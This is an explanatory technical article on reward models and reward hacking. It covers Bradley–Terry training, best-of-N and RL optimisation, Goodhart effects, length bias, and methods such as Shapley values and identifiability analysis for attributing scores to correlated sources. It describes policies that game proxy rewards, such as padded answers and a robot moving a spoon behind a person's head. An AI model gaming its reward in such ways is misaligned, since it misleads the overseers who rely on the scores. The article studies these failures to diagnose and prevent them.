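# Tracing a reward model's scores and errors to their sources

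## Reward models, reward hacking and the question of attribution

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers train it on people's choices between responses, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of response people preferred, and then use the scores to improve a language model. The best-known such procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy is the language model that developers train or select for high scores.

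A reward model may give an answer a high score because the answer is correct, is long, agrees with the user, or has bold headings. Attribution means estimating how much of a score, or of an error in the score, came from each source. Anyone repairing a faulty reward model needs some estimate of this, because careless raters and a quirk of the network require different remedies.

### Training on pairs of responses

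Training starts from a prompt x, two responses y1 and y2, and a label that records which one a rater preferred. Most reward models then rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to about 95%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to train a reward model. Developers take a language model already fine-tuned on example answers, add a linear layer that outputs one number, and adjust the parameters to minimise the average of −log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where r is the score, x the prompt, y_w the preferred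 response and y_l the rejected one. This loss is large when the rejected response outscores the preferred one and close to zero when the preferred response leads by a wide margin.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so any quantity f(x) that depends on the prompt alone cancels when added to both. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by such a quantity, and they prove that equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities. So a cooking answer that scores 4 is not necessarily better than a legal answer that scores 2, since the raters never compared them. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the related point that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. For example, a dataset that pairs poems only with poems gives no basis for ranking a poem against a recipe.

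A trained reward model outputs a definite number for each answer, but training leaves the zero point arbitrary, and researchers usually set it by convention. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's responses averaged 0.

### Two ways of using the score

The simpler method is best-of-N: draw N responses from the policy, score them all, and keep the highest. The policy itself does not change.

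The other method is reinforcement learning, which alters the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The quantity they maximise is the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The problem has an exact solution:

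π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(score/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. A shift in the scores that depends only on the prompt cancels here too. Since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, nobody can compute it for a real language model, and training only approximates the optimum.

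Best-of-N also moves the output away from the reference. The KL divergence between them is given by the standard formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5.9 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) for N = 1,000. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence as a common measure of how hard each method optimises, because in their experiments reinforcement learning produced far more of it than best-of-N did.

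### Why small errors grow

The score is only a proxy reward. The true reward is the value the response has by the standard the designers intended. Under the solution above, a small gap between the two can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model overrates one of them by 0.1. With β set to 0.02, as in one of the training experiments in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), the optimal policy produces the overrated answer e^5 times as often as the other, or about 148 times. The scale of the scores also matters. Multiplying every score by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can lead to different policies.

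*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains the growth of errors in best-of-N as a winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the item. Similarly, the highest-scoring of N responses tends to have a score that exceeds its real quality, and this tendency strengthens as N rises.

Selecting for random noise is not enough to lower the true reward, though. Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the proxy is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)) of a point of true reward. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, that is 0.8 of a point. As the proxy reward increases, the true reward therefore rises more slowly on average, but it does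 not fall.

In practice, optimising against a proxy reward model often raises the true reward at first and then lowers it. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" stand-in for human judges, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller proxies on the labels. The gold score rose and then fell under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, the gold score fitted the formula d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to N = 60,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where the true reward is whether the answer is right.

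More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a ceiling on the achievable true reward that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for strongly diminishing returns is firmer than the evidence for the exact form. Both scaling studies also measure one network's errors against another network's scores, not against human judgments.

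Not every error causes true reward to decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. All its scores are wrong, but it still selects the right answers. Khalaf and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on the selection method, true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start as optimisation increases. Which one occurs depends on how the error relates to the responses that optimisation favours. For attribution, this means that the size of an error on a fixed test set (the audit distribution) is a poor guide to the harm it will do. An error that is rare in the audit distribution may be pervasive in the responses a policy produces after optimisation (the policy-induced distribution).

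### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward, or while lowering it. Formal definitions are narrower. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if increasing it can never decrease the true reward, and they find that almost no imperfect proxy qualifies. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a more usable test in *Correlated Proxies*. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what that policy achieved. The correlation requirement excludes trivial cases, such as optimising the exact opposite of the true reward, and the comparison with the base policy supplies a threshold, without which any mediocre result might count as a hack.

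Length is an everyday example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on human preferences about answers to open-ended questions, and its average answer grew from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230. When they compared scores only between answers of similar length, just 2% of the gain in score remained, though 53% remained on technical questions from Stack Exchange. They also trained a policy without the reward model, rewarding only closeness to a longer target length. It beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward model. The judges were language models, which may also favour length, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge.

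Those were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that an older reward model still favoured wordy answers, but several newer ones penalised them. Developers had trained the newer models on data curated to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. As a result, a concise wrong answer can outscore a long correct one.

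### What there is to explain, and the possible sources

A reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, so explaining why an answer got 3.2 requires a baseline. The difference between two scores on the same prompt is better defined, since training fits that difference. An error rate, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, belongs to a whole dataset and changes with the dataset. The gain a policy makes in training, which Singhal and colleagues divided into a part due to length and a remainder, depends on the policy and the optimiser as well as on the reward model.

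The sources fall into five kinds:

- Features of the response. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. Others, such as sycophancy (agreeing with or deferring to the user), are much harder to measure.
- Components of the network, such as a layer or a direction in its internal activity.
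- Training examples. The three preference datasets in *A Long Way to Go* all leaned slightly toward longer answers.
- Raters, who may be human or may be other language models. Lamparth and colleagues note that estimates of how far a reward model relies on a feature depend on who did the labelling.
- The starting model, meaning the pretrained network that developers turned into a reward model. Fein and colleagues cite evidence that reward models rank responses from their own base-model family slightly higher on average.

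These are different levels of description more than competing explanations. The same length effect could appear as a regression coefficient, a direction inside the network, a few thousand skewed training pairs, and a habit of some hurried raters. If one analysis attributes 30% of an error to length and another attributes 30% to a group of raters, the two may well be the same 30%, so adding them would be a mistake.

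### Causes and hacks

People often confuse the question of what raises a reward model's score with the question of whether raising it that way counts as hacking. A researcher with access to the reward model can in principle answer the first without any view about what makes a response good, but needs a standard of true reward to answer the second.

A longer answer may be more informative, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, so showing that length raises the score does not prove that the reward model is at fault. Fein and colleagues are unusually explicit about their standard, which is that, with correctness held fixed, wordiness alone should not cause a wrong answer to outscore a right one. They do not require a reward model to ignore length in general. Their standard is easy to apply to maths problems with checkable answers, but it would be much harder to say what should be held fixed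 when someone asks for advice about a difficult relative.

Calling a feature spurious also requires a standard, because it means that the feature predicts preference in the data but does not itself make a response better. Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are known. Because this definition refers to the true reward, the scores alone cannot establish that a feature is spurious. Whether a feature counts as spurious also depends on which other features are listed and on the audit distribution.

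### Activations, the scoring head and sparse autoencoders

Some methods analyse the network's internal activations. As a language model processes text, each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden activations. A typical reward model passes the final layer's list for the last token, h, to a scoring head, which computes the weighted sum r = w·h + c, with learned weights w and a constant c. The difference between two scores is therefore w·(h1 − h2), and any way of writing h as a sum of parts also divides the score into parts. The individual numbers in h rarely correspond to a recognisable concept, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to approximate h as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It gives h ≈ b + a1·d1 + a2·d2 + …, where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction and nearly all the strengths a are zero for any given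 text. Training balances accurate reconstruction against using few features. Each active feature contributes its strength times w·d to the score, and a remainder covers whatever the reconstruction missed. Researchers name the features afterwards ("hedging", "bullet points") by examining texts that activate them, and a name can be wrong. This decomposition of the score is also limited to the final layer, because earlier activations pass through further nonlinear steps before they reach the head.

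### Sources that vary together

In a hypothetical dataset, every answer with an extra hundred words also contains one extra relevant fact, and raters' choices fit a 2-point advantage for such answers. One reward model could give 2 points for the fact and nothing for the words. Another could do the reverse, and a third could give a point for each. All three would fit the data perfectly and have identical accuracy on new pairs of the same kind, so more such pairs would not distinguish them.

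Real features are usually less closely related than this, but they are still dependent, meaning that knowing one tells you something about another. Long answers tend to contain more information and more formatting, and Lamparth and colleagues describe spurious features in general as partly informative about quality and correlated with one another. The stronger the dependence, the more any estimate of separate effects relies on the few unusual answers that have one feature without the other, such as long answers with no content. How much of the joint credit each feature gets then depends partly on the rule chosen for dividing it. Dependence also makes it harder to distinguish true value from error, because a feature that accompanies quality can act as a proxy for it in the score.

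This matters mainly because policies can produce answers unlike those in the dataset. Padding is easier to produce than facts, and training against the second reward model rewards a policy for adding words without adding facts.

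## Dividing credit among sources that vary together

Several common rules divide the credit that correlated sources share. They can give very different answers about the same reward model, even when everyone agrees on how it computes its scores.

### A worked example

Suppose that a reward model's score is exactly r = q + 0.5L, where q is the quality of an answer and L is its length. Both are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Suppose too that they follow bell curves, so that the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line. Answers one unit longer than average are then 0.6 units better on average.

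The variance of the score is

Var(r) = Var(q) + 0.5² × Var(L) + 2 × 0.5 × Cov(q, L) = 1 + 0.25 + 0.60 = 1.85.

Quality contributes 1 and length contributes 0.25. The last term, 0.60, comes from the covariance between quality and length, which equals their correlation here because both variances are 1. Good answers tend to be long, so the two contributions usually push the score in the same direction, which spreads the scores further apart. This shared term is about a third of the variance and belongs to neither source. The number of shared terms grows quickly with the number of sources. The formula for three correlated inputs in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) has three, and a list of 20 features could have 190.

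One way to give length a share is to measure how well length alone predicts the score. For an answer of length L, the best guess at its quality is 0.6L, so the best guess at its score is 0.6L + 0.5L = 1.1L. The variance of that guess is 1.1² = 1.21, which is 65% of the score's total variance of 1.85. Adding quality to the prediction explains the remaining 0.64.

The analyst could equally well start with quality. The best guess at an answer's length is then 0.6q, and the best guess at its score is q + 0.3q = 1.3q, which explains 1.3² = 1.69 of the variance. Length explains the remaining 0.16, or 9% of the total, compared with 65% when it enters first. Averaging the two orders is a compromise that gives length 37%.

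| Rule | Quality | Length | Sum | Length as a share of 1.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each source enters first | 1.69 | 1.21 | 2.90 | 65% |
| Each source enters last | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 9% |
| Average over both orders | 1.165 | 0.685 | 1.85 | 37% |

Only the averages add up to the variance of the score, because the first row counts the overlap twice and the second leaves it out. If the sources were independent, all three rows would be the same, with 1 for quality and 0.25 for length. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, note that there is only one way to divide the variance among independent inputs, and that none of the many proposals they review is as unambiguous for correlated inputs.

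These shares also depend on which answers the analyst studies. On a set of answers where quality and length were uncorrelated, the same reward model's scores would have a variance of 1.25, and length would account for 20% of it. The correlation among answers to the same prompt matters most, because training only fits differences between such answers. Hard questions may get answers that are both long and poor, which would lower the correlation across a whole dataset without changing it within any prompt.

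### Slopes and omitted variables

Analysts often want a slope instead of a share, meaning the amount by which the score rises for each extra unit of length. In the example this is 0.5 by construction. But a regression of the score on length alone gives 1.1, because longer answers are also better and the regression credits length with the effect of that extra quality:

slope on length alone = 0.5 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.1.

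In general, the slope is the true coefficient of length plus the coefficient of the missing variable times the rate at which that variable rises with length. The second term, called omitted-variable bias, arises whenever the missing variable affects the score and is correlated with an included one. It can also reverse the sign of the slope. If the correlation between quality and length were −0.6, the slope would be 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and a reward model that rewards length would appear to penalise it. A larger sample does not remove the bias, because the estimate still converges to the wrong value.

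Including quality in the regression removes the bias. In effect, the regression subtracts from each answer's length the part that its quality predicts, leaving L − 0.6q. The remainder has variance 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and its covariance with the score is 1.1 − 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.32. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correct slope, 0.32 / 0.64 = 0.5. The estimate therefore comes entirely from answers that are longer or shorter than their quality predicts.

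This works so well because the example treats quality as something an analyst can measure. In practice, the analyst usually has only a rating of it. If that rating contains as much noise as signal, controlling for it lowers the slope on length from 1.1 to only 0.87, rather than to 0.5. A regression that is said to "control for quality" may therefore remove less than half of the bias.

Whether 1.1 is wrong depends on which effect we want to measure and why length and quality vary together. If longer answers are better because they have room for more facts, 1.1 is the correct total effect of an extra unit of length, with 0.5 coming directly and 0.6 through quality. If instead good answers need more words, padding a poor answer doesn't improve its quality and raises the score by only 0.5 per unit. Both accounts predict the same correlation and scores, so no regression on these data can distinguish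 between them.

Correlation causes a further difficulty even when the regression includes every relevant variable. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, point out that the value of a regression coefficient does not depend on the correlation between the variables, while the width of its confidence interval does. With two variables, correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated coefficient by

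1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation. The factor is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6 and about 10 at 0.95. An analyst facing the higher correlation needs roughly ten times as many answers for the precision that uncorrelated features would have given. At a correlation of exactly 1 the formula divides by zero and no number of answers is enough. In the worked example the score has no other sources, so a handful of answers would reveal the coefficients at any correlation below 1. A real reward model responds to many things that are not on the analyst's list, and these act as noise.

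### Dependence and interaction

People easily confuse dependence between sources with interaction because both prevent the separate contributions from adding up. Dependence concerns which answers exist, while interaction concerns how the reward model scores them.

The score q + 0.5L has no interaction. An extra unit of length adds 0.5 to good and bad answers alike, so the analyst can divide any single answer's score into q and 0.5L, however strongly the two are correlated. Their dependence causes a problem only when the analyst divides the variance of the scores.

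When sources interact, even a single score can't be divided cleanly between them. Suppose quality (q) and length (L) are now independent, and the score is q + 0.5L + 0.3qL. An extra unit of length would add 0.5 + 0.3q, which is more for a good answer than for a poor one, so the product term would belong to both sources. The variance would be 1 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 1.34, and the final 0.09 could be predicted only from quality and length together.

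Comparing the orders of entry might suggest which problem is present. In the correlated example, length explained less when entered last, because quality had already explained the variation they share. With the interaction, length explains more when entered last (0.34 against 0.25), because the product term becomes predictable only once both sources are known.

The effects of interaction and correlation can cancel. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) shows this with two cases of the formula Y = X1 + X2 + c·X1·X2, where both features have a variance of 1. In the first case, c is zero and the features are independent. In the second, c is √6, a strong interaction, and the features have a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, each feature alone explains half of the variance and the pair explains all of it. Many measures of feature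 importance rely only on how much variance each subset of features explains, so they cannot distinguish the two cases.

To separate the effects, König and colleagues fit the best additive model, which is a sum of one curve for each feature. Whatever this model cannot reproduce is the pure interaction, and its variance is what interaction adds to the joint prediction. The rest of the discrepancy is due to dependence. They prove that this split is unique under mild assumptions. In their second case, where the total variance is 10.5, the formulas give 2.7 for interaction and −2.7 for dependence. For the quality-and-length score, the formulas give 0 for interaction and −1.05 for dependence, which is 1.85 minus the 2.90 in the first row of the table.

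The split still depends on the data because, as König and colleagues note, what counts as a pure interaction changes with the dependence between the features. When X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.5, separate curves for each can explain 64% of the variance of their product. So an additive model may fit a reward model's scores well on ordinary answers and still miss an interaction that shows up when a policy produces unusual ones.

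### Shapley values

The averages in the last row of the table are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. It starts from a function v that assigns a number to every set of sources, such as the variance that the set explains. The analyst adds the sources one at a time, records how much v rises when source i joins, and averages this over every possible order:

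share of source i = average over all orders of [v(earlier sources and i) − v(earlier sources)].

With two sources there are two orders. Length adds 1.21 in one and 0.16 in the other, and the average is 0.685.

The Shapley value is attractive because it is the only rule that meets four requirements most people would accept. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) lists these standard requirements. The shares must add up to the total. Two sources that always contribute equally must get equal shares, and a source that never contributes must get nothing. If v is the sum of two functions, each source's share must be the sum of its shares under the two.

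Exact calculation takes a lot of computation, since 20 features have over a million subsets. Analysts therefore sample subsets or orders, but Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) warn in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* that two runs of the same procedure can rank the features differently. Their correction reduced this sampling variance by as much as 90% in some cases, but it doesn't address a larger problem. The four requirements take v as given, so two analysts who accept all four can still disagree completely if they choose different functions for v.

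### Two versions for a single score

The choice of v matters most when the analyst wants to explain one particular score. The function then has to say what score to expect when only some of the answer's features are known, and this requires an assumption about the others. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare the two usual choices:

- The observational version averages over answers that share the known features. If the answer is known to be long, the average is over long answers, which tend to be good. This keeps the correlations in the data.
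- The interventional version fixes the known features and lets the others vary as they do in the whole dataset. It combines the known length with every level of quality, including combinations that hardly ever occur, and so breaks the correlations.

A padded answer with average quality (q = 0) and a length two units above average (L = 2) scores 1, while the average score is 0. The interventional version credits the whole point to length and none to quality, which matches the formula q + 0.5L.

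The observational calculation introduces length and quality one at a time, in each order. If length comes first, the expected score rises from 0 to 2.2, because answers this long have an average quality of 1.2. Learning that the quality is only 0 then lowers it by 1.2. If quality comes first, the expected score stays at 0, and learning the length then raises it by 1. Averaging the two orders gives length 1.6 and quality −0.6. Quality gets a negative contribution even though it is average, because it is lower than expected for an answer of this length.

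Chen and colleagues use a slightly larger example, f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 at the point (1, 1, 1), with all three features averaging 0. The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3 regardless of correlation. The observational values match these if the features are independent, but if x2 and x3 have correlation ρ, they become 2 + ρ/2 for x2 and 3 − ρ/2 for x3. At a correlation of 0.6 they are 2.3 and 2.7, and as the correlation approaches 1 they both approach 2.5. Credit moves from the feature with the larger coefficient to the one with the smaller, although f has not changed.

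The argument for the interventional version is that it describes the model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by both versions. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. The observational version had given some credit to features that were merely correlated with those the model used, and changing such features has little or no effect on the prediction. In a separate analysis of mortality data, the observational version credited body mass index, which the model did not include.

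The argument for observational values is that people often care more about the world than about one fitted model. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then fitted a Lasso, a regression that tends to select one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because observational values gave credit to genes the Lasso had skipped. However, they got a similar improvement by keeping the interventional values and switching to a regression that spreads weight across correlated features. That took seconds, while estimating the observational values took six hours.

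Goldwasser and Hooker raise another objection, that ignoring the correlations makes the results depend on how a model behaves where it has very little data. This is a serious drawback when explaining loan decisions, since few real applicants have the odd combinations of features that the method tests. It matters less for reward models, because a policy in training may well produce such combinations, for example long answers with no content, and a developer needs to know how they would score. The interventional version therefore seems better for predicting what a policy will exploit, and the observational version for describing what accompanies high scores in a dataset.

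However, a reward model reads text and has no separate inputs for quality and length, so analysts often calculate these values from a simpler formula fitted to a list of features. The interventional values then accurately describe that formula, but they are only as reliable as the formula's predictions for answers that nobody has scored.

### The problem of copies

Verdinelli and Wasserman object that Shapley values do not handle correlation properly. They imagine d identical variables, each with a variance of 1, where only the first affects the outcome, with coefficient β. Alone, it would explain β² of the variance, but its Shapley value is only β²/d, because all the copies predict the outcome equally well and so receive equal credit. With ten copies, the variable that affects the outcome gets a tenth of the credit and the other nine get the rest.

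An analyst's choice of which features to list can change how credit is divided. Suppose the list in the quality-and-length example includes the number of characters as well as the number of words, and the two are perfectly correlated. The Shapley share of words falls from 37% to 23%, and characters also get 23%. Length's total share therefore rises from 37% to 46%, and quality's falls from 63% to 54%, although the reward model and the answers are the same. When no single feature accounts for much of a score, the reason may only be that the list contains several versions of the same feature.

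Verdinelli and Wasserman also object that the average includes many predictions nobody would use, such as one that leaves out the most important variables. They prefer to measure how much a variable would contribute if it kept its own distribution but were independent of the others. In the quality-and-length example, this decorrelated importance is 0.25 for length and 1 for quality, whatever the correlation. The drawback is that the values add up to 1.25, not 1.85, because the measure leaves out the shared term instead of assigning it to either variable.

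When one of d identical variables is the true cause, decorrelated importance gives it the full β², but with an infinitely wide confidence interval. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider this appropriate, since no data could show which of the variables is responsible. This seems right, and it is an advantage over the Shapley value, which gives β²/d with no sign of this uncertainty. Shapley values remain useful for sharing out a total. But if the aim is to find a cause, equal shares for indistinguishable candidates are a convention and should not count as evidence about any of them.

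Decorrelated importance is hard to estimate even when the variables are not perfect copies, because it requires predictions for combinations of values that rarely occur. In Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations with 10,000 observations, no method did well in every case, and the most flexible version of the measure rarely did well. They got their best results by assuming a simple form for the effect of the variable of interest.

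### What preference data can identify

In the cases so far, the score itself was available for study. Training a reward model is harder because developers see only people's choices and have to infer what produced them. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available would determine it. In the earlier dataset, extra words always came with extra facts, so their separate effects were not identifiable. A reward model could therefore predict preferences accurately and still have learned to reward the wrong one of the two.

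In an early systematic study of the problem, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues defined a true reward for each of three simulated robot tasks and used it to label pairs of robot movements. They trained reward models on about 52,000 pairs with the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for language models, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

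| Task | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the successful one, so poor optimisation did not cause the failures.

In the feeding task, the true reward depended on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In most of the training examples the spoon approached from the front, where this distance is almost interchangeable with the signed difference in position (positive in front of the mouth, negative behind it). The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference instead. It still distinguished feeding from spilling, but it gave even higher scores to moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's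 head.

In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues removed features that were irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint speed. The more of these they removed, the better the policy did. Accuracy on held-out preferences also improved slightly, so the data contained some evidence against the irrelevant features. Across their experiments, however, that accuracy only weakly predicted the policy's performance, and sometimes the policy got worse as accuracy improved.

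These were small reward models for robots, trained on computer-generated preferences, so the failure rates are weak evidence about language models in 2026. The reasoning still applies to language models, because held-out pairs from the same source have the same correlations as the training pairs.

### Identifying what raters want

Correlation also makes it hard to tell raters apart. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) considers a population in which half the users always choose the more helpful of two answers and the other half the more honest one. The task is to guess from a single choice which kind of user made it. Across answers, helpfulness and honesty each follow a bell curve, and their correlation is ρ.

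If one answer is more helpful and the other is more honest, the choice reveals the user's criterion at once. If the same answer is better on both counts, every user picks it and the choice reveals nothing, so a guess is wrong half the time. The second situation has probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Half of that is the error rate of the best possible guess:

error = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

The error is zero at a correlation of −1, where the criteria always conflict. It is 25% for uncorrelated criteria, 35% at a correlation of 0.6, and 50% at a correlation of 1, which is chance. Kobalczyk and colleagues trained neural networks on simulated choices of this kind and found error rates close to the theoretical minimum. The networks did worse when the criteria were more strongly correlated in training.

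More choices from the same user help as long as the correlation is below 1. After ten choices, the best possible guess would be wrong about 1.5% of the time at a correlation of 0.6 and about 17% of the time at 0.95. At a correlation of 1, it would still be wrong half the time after a million choices. Identification therefore takes many more choices when the correlation is strong, but is impossible only when it is perfect. With noisy raters and a limited budget, the practical difference between strong and perfect correlation may be small.

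Another obstacle is the form of the question that developers ask raters. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study how the values that people place on different responses vary together across a population. For example, someone who likes one formal answer may tend to like other formal answers too. They assume that these values follow a joint bell curve and prove that the correlations can't be identified from comparisons between pairs, no matter how many there are, but can be identified when raters choose the best of three responses.

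For example, three answers could be equally popular in two different populations. In the first, people's opinions of the three are unrelated. In the second, two of the answers are formal and nearly identical, so each person values them almost equally. The third is informal, and people's opinions of it are unrelated to their opinions of the other two. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 in both populations, so pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish the populations. But if people choose the best of all three, each answer gets a third of the votes in the first population, while in the second the informal answer gets half and the two formal answers get about a quarter each.

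This result concerns correlations between people's valuations of different responses, not between features of a single response, such as length and quality. Asking people to pick the best of three responses would help a developer learn which tastes go together. It would not separate the effect of words from the effect of facts when the two always occur together, any more than asking them to choose between two would.

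### What restores identification

The most direct solution is to intervene by changing one source while holding the others fixed. If an analyst could lengthen an answer by one unit without affecting its quality, the score in the worked example would rise by 0.5, whether the correlation in the original data was 0.6 or 0.99. Measuring the reward model's response to length this way takes a few edited answers instead of thousands of natural ones. In practice this is difficult, because almost any edit that adds words also changes something else. Scoring edited answers also measures only the reward model's behavior, so an analyst who wants to learn what people want has to show the edited answers to raters.

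Developers can also collect data in which the sources conflict, such as excellent short answers and empty long ones. Lowering the correlation between quality and length from 0.95 to 0.6 would shrink the variance of the estimated coefficients by a factor of more than six. Conflict between raters helps in the same way. Kobalczyk and colleagues built a dataset from existing ratings of helpfulness and honesty, with simulated users who followed one or the other. Reward models trained with conflicts in only half of the pairs were significantly worse at adapting to a user than those trained with conflicts in three quarters or all of them. Tien and colleagues recommend covering a wider range of possible behaviour and asking for new preferences as training proceeds.

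Gathering more conversations may not produce such conflicts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that users' objectives can influence both the prompts they write and the feedback they give. For example, programmers might mostly ask about code and also prefer short answers. A reward model trained on their choices could not separate a general preference for short answers about code from programmers' own taste for short answers, unless the data also included programmers asking about other things or other people asking about code. The paper therefore recommends that developers control these hidden factors when they collect preferences, instead of relying on whatever users happen to supply.

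An analyst who has neither interventions nor conflicting data has to state an assumption. They might assume that length has no effect on quality, that each source has a linear effect, or that some feature has no effect at all, and such assumptions can be enough to produce a single answer. In the worked example, assuming that good answers need more words, and not the reverse, would justify entering quality first and giving length 9% of the variance. The opposite assumption would justify giving length 65%. The data fit both assumptions equally well, so the choice has to rest on other evidence, such as knowledge of how people write or an experiment on a different set of answers.

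## Splitting a score into true value and error

The simplest attribution has only two sources. Write the proxy reward U as

U = V + X,

where V is the true value of a response and X is the error, meaning whatever remains after subtracting V from the score. If optimisation raises a policy's average score, the gain splits in the same way:

gain in U = gain in V + gain in X.

The first term is real improvement, and the second is the part that hacking can explain. Unlike shares of variance, averages add up even when V and X are correlated, so this split needs no rule for dividing credit. But developers rarely know V, so most work on this split is theoretical and concerns what happens to V when someone selects responses for a high U.

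*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses this sum to model Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The paper finds that if X is independent of V, the outcome depends on the tail of X.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is its extreme end. A tail is light if the probability of exceeding a value falls quickly as the value grows, and heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Height has a light tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average adult. Wealth has a heavy tail, since many people own more than a thousand times the average. Two strangers with an extreme combined height are probably both tall, but if their combined wealth is extreme, probably one is very rich and the other is ordinary.

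A response's score is the sum of its true value V and its error X. Suppose we keep only responses that score above a threshold t. A response with V = 1 needs an error of more than t − 1 to pass, while one with V = 0 needs an error of more than t. The table shows how many times more likely the better response is to pass, for three kinds of error that are independent of V.

| Error | t = 2 | t = 4 | t = 10 |
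|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7.0 | 43 | about 15,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, P(X > x) = x^(−2.5) | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

With normal error, the better response's advantage grows without limit as the threshold rises, so strict selection keeps favouring higher V. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that strict selection has this effect for any independent error whose tail is light enough for the advantage to grow without limit. If V has no upper limit, its expected value after selection also rises without limit.

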